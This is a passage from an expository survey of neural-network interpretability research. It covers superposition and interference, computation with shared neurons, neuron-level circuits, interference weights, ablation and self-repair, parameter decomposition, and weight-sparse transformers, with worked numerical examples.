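Suppose each of the three features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others. A network could store A and B separately and ignore C, which gives an average squared error of 0.01. If all three share the two dimensions, errors occur only when at least two are active, and the average falls to about 0.00015. But if each feature is active half the time, sharing gives a larger error (0.56) than ignoring C (0.50). Many properties of text are rare, such as being about penguins or tax law.

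In 2022, Elhage and others at Anthropic showed that networks can learn this trade-off. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks stored more of them, up to all five arranged in a pentagon.

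### Interference in 12,288 dimensions

GPT-3's residual stream has 12,288 dimensions, so it can hold only 12,288 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that overlap slightly. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√*d* in size, which is 0.009 for GPT-3. If 100 features are active, each disturbs the reading of any other feature by about this much. Some raise the reading and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and the total is typically √100 × 0.009 = 0.09. In general, *k* active features cause interference of about √(*k*/*d*). *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this estimate.

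Choosing the directions more cleverly would not reduce their overlap much. For a million random directions in 12,288 dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) overlap is 0.00902. Under a bound that Shi and colleagues review, no choice of directions can bring it below 0.00897.

With interference of 0.09, readings are close to 0 for inactive features and close to 1 for active ones. If the network stored a million features and counted any reading above ½ as active, it would make a false detection in about one vector out of 65. With 1,000 active features, however, the interference rises to 0.29, and each vector would produce about 40,000 false detections. The number of features active at once matters much more than the number stored.

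These figures assume that the interference mostly cancels. If all 100 contributions had the same sign, they would add up to 0.9. To guarantee accurate linear readings for every combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. The overlaps also create unwanted connections between features, called interference weights, which *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines.

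### Computing with shared neurons

A network that stores its features in superposition may still give each calculation its own neuron, but calculations can also share neurons. Suppose a network needs the AND of two features, such as "the text is in French" and "the text is about law". One neuron can compute it with ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), as in the SHA-256 network. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair this way takes 499,500 neurons.

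*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use far fewer neurons. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features. It adds up its features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is on when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of features *a* and *b*, one averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

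Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each is connected to each of the 1,000 features with a probability of 5%. Then *a* and *b* have about 25 neurons in common:

| Active features | What the 25 shared neurons do | Average reading for "*a* and *b*" |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | All give 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | Most give 1, but those also connected to *c* give 2 | 1.05 |
| *a* and *c* | Those also connected to *c*, about 1 in 20, give 1 | 0.05 |
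| *c* and *e* | Those also connected to both, about 1 in 400, give 1 | 0.0025 |

The readings are accurate enough to tell true from false, with about one fiftieth of the neurons. But an analyst examining a single neuron will see it respond to any two of about 50 unrelated features, which makes 1,225 possible pairs.

Hänni and colleagues proved how the required number of neurons grows with the number of features, *m*, when only a fixed number can be active at once. If each feature has its own input, a power of log *m* is enough. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it takes about √*m* neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. The abstract gives *m*<sup>2/3</sup> for this case, but in the theorems that larger figure applies to networks with many layers. Small errors in one layer of such a network would grow in the next, so the researchers add a correction layer after each AND layer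 to push the readings back toward 0 and 1. Even then, the network can fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

For a million features, √*m* is 1,000 and *m*<sup>2/3</sup> is 10,000, while the number of pairs is about 500 billion. But the logarithmic factors are large. Shi and colleagues note that (log₂ *m*)<sup>8</sup>, which appears in the simplest version of the theorem, is 25 billion for a million features. The theorems are therefore little help in estimating how many neurons a real model would need. They also assume that every feature is either on or off, and they prove that suitable weights exist without showing that training finds them.

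Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features readable. A researcher may therefore detect a feature in a network's activations even if no later layer uses it.

### A limit on the number of computed features

The number of features that *n* dimensions can store grows exponentially with *n*. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that *n* neurons can compute far fewer features, at most on the order of *n*²/log *n*.

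The proof counts how many different tasks the parameters can specify. Suppose one architecture must compute any list of ANDs, in any order, with only its parameters changing. Three ANDs can appear in six orders, so the parameters need at least six settings, which takes three bits. For *M* ANDs there are at least *M*! orders, and specifying one takes about *M* log *M* bits. A network made of a few *n* × *n* matrices, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, has only a constant multiple of *n*² bits. *M* log *M* can't exceed this, which gives the limit. For 10,000 neurons, the limit is about 7.5 million features if we ignore the constant factor.

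Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit. It computes any list of *M* ANDs with about √*M* log *M* neurons, and its answers are exact if at most two input features are active. In the simplest case, each AND has its own random set of neurons, called a channel, and both inputs go to every neuron in it. Allowing ten active inputs multiplies the required number of neurons by more than 10,000.

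Adler and Shavit's limit doesn't rule out the all-pairs network of Hänni and colleagues, which computes around *m*²/2 ANDs with roughly √*m* neurons. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, and it is weaker when the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The all-pairs network always computes the same ANDs, so its parameters don't have to specify a choice among many tasks.

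The two approaches also give different capacities for deep networks. A width of *d* supports about *d*<sup>1.5</sup> features in Hänni and colleagues' construction and nearly *d*² in Adler and Shavit's. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher figure to rounding after each stage. According to Shi and colleagues, exact readings alone can't explain the differences among the published bounds, because the tasks and the resources counted also differ.

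Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions the stored vector needs if each AND has its own output neuron. For 100 active features out of a million, their leading-order formulas give between 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, depending on the neurons' threshold and the error tolerance. GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions would be too few, although they are enough to detect the same features one at a time. An AND combines the noise of two readings, and about 100 million pairs have exactly one active member. With a threshold halfway between one active feature and two, a network of GPT-3's width would produce more than 4,000 false positives among these pairs, compared with only 4,950 pairs in which both members are active.

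### Whether training finds such solutions

Researchers have disagreed about a small test case since 2025. A network with 50 neurons receives 100 numbers, each zero 98% of the time, and must output the ReLU of each one. If neurons aren't shared between numbers, the network can handle only 50 of them. Braun and others reported that a trained network did better, but Bhagat and others traced its advantage to an extra connection that mixed the inputs into the target.

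In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed that connection. When they trained the network to minimize the average squared error, it handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it handled all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalizes large errors more. An error of 1 counts as much as sixteen errors of ½, compared with four under squared error. Under the fourth-power loss, handling only half the inputs is about 28 times worse than the solution the network found.

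In that solution, each input activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is shared by 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. Because the inputs share neurons, the network makes its outputs smaller than they should be to limit interference.

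In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas and found channels like those in the theoretical construction. The two inputs of an AND had positive weights to the same neurons far more often than expected by chance. As the formulas grew, the channels stopped fitting and accuracy broke down. But training doesn't always produce this design. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a small network trained on the all-pairs task learned dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the constructions.

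These experiments show that training can produce computation in superposition, but the outcome depends on the task and on how training measures errors. Language models learn by raising the probability of the correct next token, so the results for squared errors and fourth powers do not apply to them directly.

### Small circuits made of neurons

If language models compute in superposition, individual neurons should be poor units for analysis. Many researchers therefore replace them with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., ICML 2026) tested whether this replacement is necessary.

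The researchers used four tasks in which Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, must choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, after "The parents" it should choose "are" over "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each task, they selected the units with the largest estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested those units on 40 other pairs.

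They measured the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb. To test a circuit's faithfulness, they fixed everything outside it at its average value and checked how much of this difference remained. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit fixed and 3.8 with only the circuit free, faithfulness is 0.95. To test completeness, they fixed the circuit instead and left everything else free. The best score is 0, because fixing a complete circuit removes the whole difference.

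About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, although the model has roughly 459,000 at each token position. These circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of an MLP's output, each of which is a sum of contributions from thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before this sum, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

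Researchers examined how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Still, the researchers say a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

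These results weaken the case for replacing neurons, but they don't show that each neuron has only one function. Tasks can share neurons even when the circuit for every task is small. In the 50-neuron network, for example, a researcher who studied a single input would find a circuit of 5 to 7 neurons, although each of those neurons also serves about ten other inputs.

The results don't rule out superposition in the residual stream either. We would expect the much larger circuits for MLP outputs if features don't line up with individual entries. But this misalignment alone doesn't prove superposition, because features at right angles can also be spread over several entries. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each feature affects both entries, but the features don't interfere with each other.

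*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined what learned features add in 13 publicly available transcoders. A transcoder is a trained substitute for an MLP layer that uses only a few of its many features at a time. Many features were near copies of single neurons, meaning that they read from and write to almost the same directions. These copies typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but they were much rarer in early layers. Most of the other features changed from one training run to the next, so they may reflect the transcoder's training more than the model's structure.

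When a neuron was most active, its meaning was about as clear as that of a transcoder feature. When less active, it responded to a wider mixture of things. Neurons also missed very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. Transcoder features passed this test for 75.6% of the phrases, but neurons passed for almost none. Superposition would explain this, since a model can represent a rare phrase using many neurons shared with other features, without giving it a neuron of its own. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, single neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

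## Contributions that are never switched off

An analyst who wants to explain how the debt program handles a debt of 250 can ignore the line that charges the fee, because the computer never reaches it. Large programs also leave most of their code idle. For example, a word processor doesn't run its printing code when it opens a file. To find out which code to ignore, the analyst only has to record which instructions ran.

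A dense forward pass uses every parameter on every input, except the embedding rows of tokens that don't occur in the prompt. When a ReLU neuron is off, the analyst can ignore the direction it writes, but the network still had to read the residual stream to compute that the neuron was off. Smoother activation functions such as Swish rarely output exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide how small a contribution must be before an explanation can leave it out.

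### Small contributions and canceling ones

On any one input, most contributions are small. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Someone explaining a single prediction could therefore start with the remaining 7.8%. However, the weakest neurons differ between inputs, and the researchers had to run the neurons to identify them.

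Large contributions can also cancel. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the predicted token, three others add 1 each, and seven subtract 1 each, for a net effect of 1. If the analyst ignores the signs, the contributions total 15, and covering 90% of that total takes ten of the eleven components. But the first component alone exceeds 90% of the net effect.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compares two ways of counting the components behind a single prediction in 18 models. If signs are ignored, the prediction depends on 3,000 to 200,000 neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's output), but only on dozens if contributions are measured against the net effect. The contributions against the predicted token typically add up to seven times the net effect.

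The choice of denominator explains much of this difference, so Oskin also tested the small sets directly. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, keeping eight components and setting all others at that token position to zero still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. However, the test left other positions unchanged and checked only which token ranked first. The remaining components also contributed to the stream. About three quarters of what a layer added was a fixed linear function of its input, regardless of the token the model was about to predict.

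### Interference weights in a tiny language model

Explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the weights, because the weights have to work for all inputs. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on a later one through the residual stream. For example, the virtual weight from a token to an output score is the dot product of the vector the token adds to the stream and the vector the model uses to compute the score. Because of superposition, some virtual weights are interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

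In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer they had trained at Anthropic. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 1,024 ReLU neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and a residual stream of only 256 entries. It has no layer normalization, so each output score is exactly the sum of three contributions: one directly from the current token and its position, one from attention, and one from the MLP.

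The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths gives "E" its highest score. The direct path gives the highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". But "E" is the only token that scores fairly high on all three. These invented numbers show how that can work:

| Next token | Direct | Attention | MLP | Sum |
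|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mrs | 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| ely | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ATION | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

An analyst who looked at one path at a time would come away with three wrong answers and no explanation of the right one.

Leaving out position, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever the weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues see no reason for such a weight to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. But the vectors for 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, so a change that improves one virtual weight also shifts many others.

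To study all the virtual weights, the researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices between every pair of units. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 in total:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output score | 21 million |
| Input to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to output score | 17 million |
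| Earlier input to output score, through one of four heads | 84 million |
| Earlier input to feature, through one of four heads | 84 million |
| Pair of inputs to attention score, in one of four heads | 105 million |

The original 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model computes exactly the same outputs. Some of the virtual weights have no effect on a given input, like code that an ordinary program skips. For example, a weight from "IN" does nothing when "IN" is absent. A description of the whole model still has to account for every virtual weight.

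### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. They measure the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For a weight *w* to the score of one token, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ *w*² × average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*),

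where *s* is the strength of the source and *p* is the probability that the model gives the token. Suppose the source is present, so *s* = 1. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.3 then scores 0.42. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores only 0.00008, because doubling or halving such a tiny probability hardly matters.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. In the first case, removing the weight lowers the token's score by 2. The loss then rises by 1.70 if the token is correct. Otherwise it falls by 0.30, because the other tokens become more probable. The weight is therefore helpful if the token is correct more than 15% of the time. Because the same weight helps on some inputs and hurts on others, the researchers needed a billion tokens of text to estimate these averages for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

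Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both of which make sense after "IN" in capitals. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the top ones. Size is sometimes a good guide too, as with a feature that responds to Chinese text, whose largest weights go to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones, since a feature for French word endings has harmful weights among its most effective ones. Still, in all six families, the most effective weights of all are helpful, and the best of them is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

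Another feature is active at line breaks in certain repetitive computer code. Attention to the surrounding code pushes the feature up at line breaks and other whitespace alike, but strongly negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep it off there. The weight from the line-break token is small. The largest positive weights come from positions, but positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The effectiveness ranking picked out the negative whitespace weights, whereas the size ranking picked out the position weights, which on their own suggest that the feature tracks the place in the text.

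### Why the model is still dense

The researchers then removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective:

| Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.01 |
| 15% | 0.07 |

A nat is a unit of loss. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token a probability about 1% lower, on average. So removing 70% of the weights has almost no effect on performance, and removing 85% raises the loss by less than 0.1 nats. But performance suffered badly when only 1% of the weights remained, about as many as the original model has parameters.

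A better filter might not help much. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive mean helpfulness. Keeping only enough weights to preserve most of the total helpfulness reduces the number, but not to one that a person could read:

| What to keep | Share of weights | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight with positive mean helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million |
| 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
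| 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |

Even the smallest of these sets is almost three times as large as the original model. The estimates also assume that the effects of removing weights simply add up, which they may not.

Turner and colleagues therefore describe the model as still dense in this basis, which consists of these tokens, positions, features and output scores. The same model could be sparse in another basis. Suppose 1,000 tokens that end words all raise the scores of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Describing this effect for each pair of tokens takes a million weights, but adding an intermediate unit for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 2,000. The researchers suggest that grouping tokens by language or part of speech might simplify the model in this way. Some of their transcoder's features had several meanings, so better features might also help.

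These counts come from one very small model whose loss was still falling when training ended, so they may not hold for large models. The "utions" example is more robust, because it involves only tokens and output scores and doesn't depend on how well the transcoder works.

### Removing a part and watching the output

Removing an instruction that never ran doesn't change a program's result. In a forward pass, however, every part runs, so researchers often test a part's importance by ablation, which means removing it or replacing its output and seeing what changes. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or other parts may have made up for its loss.

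In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. This should lower the predicted token's score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it can also disrupt later layers, but in most cases the score fell by less. In one example, they replaced the output of layer 18, and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the predicted token's score, also lowered it by less.

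Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount made up varied widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the score.

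Perhaps 30% of the compensation came from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, and removing the head directly lowers it by 0.5 but also shortens the stream by about 2%. The division then scales everything up by about 2%, which adds 0.3 to the score. The score therefore falls by only 0.2, although no later head or neuron has changed its output.

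When one part of a model is removed, other parts can compensate and almost completely hide its importance. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used a standard test in which GPT-2 Small must complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads copy the name to the output. Removing all three changed the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the three together with those eight did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

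A backup can be undetectable as long as the main part works. Suppose the output is

*a* + ReLU(*b* − *a*),

with *a* = *b* = 1. The second term is 0, so removing it changes nothing. Removing *a* changes nothing either, because the second term rises to 1. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single parts in the intact model can't always tell a backup like this from a part that does nothing. Their method measures the effect of removing each head twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and looks for heads whose effect grows. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But the researcher has to know the main heads in advance. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so a blind search through all groups of three would cover 487,344 of them.

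Backups sound like branches: if the main part fails, run the spare. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the correct answer's lead. The researchers adjusted these neurons in steps, with a setting λ. At λ = 1 the neurons kept their normal values, at λ = −1 they had the values for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 was halfway between. They then measured how much later units contributed to the answer, and fitted a straight line to each:

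contribution = *c* + *γ*λ.

A unit with *c* = −0.5 and *γ* = −1.5 contributes −2 in the intact model and −0.5 at λ = 0, so neutralizing the earlier neurons raises its contribution by 1.5. The unit works against the answer in both cases, but less so at λ = 0, which can look like repair. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings of λ predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well, whereas the contribution of a unit that switched on only as a backup would stay flat and then jump.

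This is compatible with the backups of Gong and colleagues. As *a* falls from 1 to 0 in the formula above, the second term rises linearly from 0 to 1, so a part can contribute nothing in the intact model and still respond in proportion to the fall in *a*. Ahmad and colleagues tested one type of question and, in GPT-2 Small, the two-name task. In that task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. They also point out that common forms of ablation, such as setting a neuron to zero or to its average, correspond to a different λ on every prompt, so two researchers who both "remove" a neuron may be making quite different changes.

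Removing several parts at once can mislead too. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it by 5. A reliable test of whether parts are irrelevant has to remove them in many combinations.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into components of which only a few matter on any one input. An analyst could then ignore the rest, much as one can ignore code that a program doesn't run. This works only if the network has different parts for different inputs, even though its architecture runs them all. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, APD, which needed a lot of computing power and careful tuning. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which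 is more reliable and needs less computation. The latest version, VPD, introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), is the first that researchers have applied to an entire language model.

VPD first writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent has one input direction *v* and one output direction *u*, and for an input *x* it adds (*v* · *x*)*u* to the matrix's output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder term makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and training keeps the remainder small.

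A second network then estimates an importance *g* between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. An importance of 1 means the output depends on the subcomponent, and 0 means removing it should make no difference. Training penalizes the sum of |*g*|ᵖ, with *p* > 0, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important.

By itself, this penalty would push every importance to zero. Training therefore also multiplies each subcomponent by a factor *m* with

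*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1,

and penalizes any change in the model's output. An important subcomponent has to stay at full strength, while an unimportant one can take any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same for every combination of these factors. This rule catches the two parts that add and subtract 5. Removing both at once is harmless, but removing only one is not, so both count as important.

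Unimportant components must be harmless in any combination, because otherwise a decomposition could pass by memorizing. It could contain a separate component for each training text that produces the right output on that text, with all other components marked as unimportant there. Removing all the others at once would not change the output, but the components would not show how the network works. Under this rule, the components for other texts can't interfere when they are present, so an explanation of one text remains valid when an analyst combines it with explanations of others.

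There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to keep or remove 100 unimportant subcomponents, so training can only sample from them. SPD draws the factors at random. VPD also uses an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the factors step by step to damage the output as much as possible.

The last penalty rises with how often a subcomponent is important. Two unrelated mechanisms that the network needs on different inputs can sometimes fit into one subcomponent. Splitting them doesn't change how many subcomponents are important on each input, but each half is important less often, which lowers the penalty.

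### What the decomposition found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding and output tables. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at a given token position. That still adds up to about 105,000 uses of subcomponents over a 512-token text, so a complete account of even one such text would be long.

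The researchers compared how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition in place:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The important subcomponents therefore reproduce much of its behavior but miss most of what it learned later.

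The subcomponents usually responded to recognizable kinds of text. In attention layers, they typically spanned several heads, which suggests that a head isn't always the right unit of analysis. When the researchers replaced all four MLP layers, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods for the same objective, although VPD then performed better on tests it had not been trained for.

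The adversary's search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some of these combinations therefore severely damages the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, but not a perfectly robust one, because an adversary can also add up many tiny interference effects in parts that otherwise hardly matter. They don't know how much robustness is enough. This question doesn't arise for ordinary code, because deleting any combination of instructions that didn't run leaves the result of that run unchanged.

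The decomposition also doesn't yet explain how the subcomponents work together. The researchers traced how strongly some subcomponents influence others, but the tracing doesn't show what function the neurons between them compute.

VPD, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, can tell two mechanisms apart only if the model needs one without the other on some inputs. According to a comment in the paper's LessWrong discussion, VPD would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every position of every prompt. The fixed linear function that Oskin found in each layer may be this kind of always-active computation.

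## Experiments that make the network sparser but keep it loop-free

A sparse transformer, in which 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, runs its instructions in the same order as a dense one, and both are straight-line code. If the lack of branches were enough to make a network readable, the two should be about equally easy to read. Researchers have trained both kinds and compared them.

### Training with few nonzero weights

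In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Each network started out dense, and the share of weights kept fell during training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also set roughly three quarters of the activations to zero.

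Each neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discourages spreading a feature over many entries. Weight sparsity also guarantees that most units don't interact and that there are no interference weights, according to the short note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a string or a set. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, single attention-head channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights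 between them.

The search, called pruning, gives every node a switch. A switched-off node is fixed at its average value over the training text. An optimizer then adjusts the switches to lower the sum of two penalties, one for errors on the task and one for the number of nodes left on. The researchers accepted a circuit when its loss on the task fell to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

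In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python equally well, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Switching off only a circuit's nodes in a sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better.

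### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Consider the code `print("hello")`, where the tokenizer treats `("` as one token and `")` as another. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
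2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result raises the score of `")` and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the query is 5 and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere. In a text of ten tokens, softmax gives the opening mark about 94% of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for other tokens, the head outputs about 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one. The sign of the output replaces a branch, as in if-conversion.

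The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far to represent nesting depth. A second head compares this average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. One open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, so the circuit classifies the list as flat, and two give 0.2, so it classifies the list as nested. But two in twenty tokens also give 0.1, so the circuit should misclassify this nested list as flat.

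The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused the unpruned model to err, as the circuit predicts. These correct predictions are better evidence than a small node count, because they concern the behavior of the whole model on new inputs.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. They simplified the bracket circuit by hand, and they doubt anyone could trace it without examples of the task. On more complex tasks, concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also did other work, though less so than in dense models.

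### What sparsity costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of neighboring numbers at once, so they can't skip zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems.

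In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of an existing dense model by the product of two sparse matrices, so they don't have to train a sparse model from scratch. This adds intermediate units, like the one for "a word has just ended" in the previous section, but each has few incoming and outgoing connections.

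They applied this to all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start:

| | Sparse factors of GPT-2 Small | Sparse from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 26.8 million | 26.8 million |
| Training text (tokens) | 20.6 million | 2.9 billion |
| Loss | 3.44 | 3.45 |

The first column leaves out the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2. Both versions keep about a third of the weights, so they are far denser than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

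As a control, Yan and colleagues also split one matrix exactly into two dense factors. Circuits made of these dense units needed more connections to preserve the same behavior. This is partly by definition, since they count every nonzero weight of a selected unit as a connection, and a dense unit has thousands.

On two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained to be sparse hardly hurt its performance or even improved it. Removing the circuit made of sparse factors hurt performance on all four. So even when a small circuit can do a task, the model may not rely on it.

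### Circuits that pruning can create

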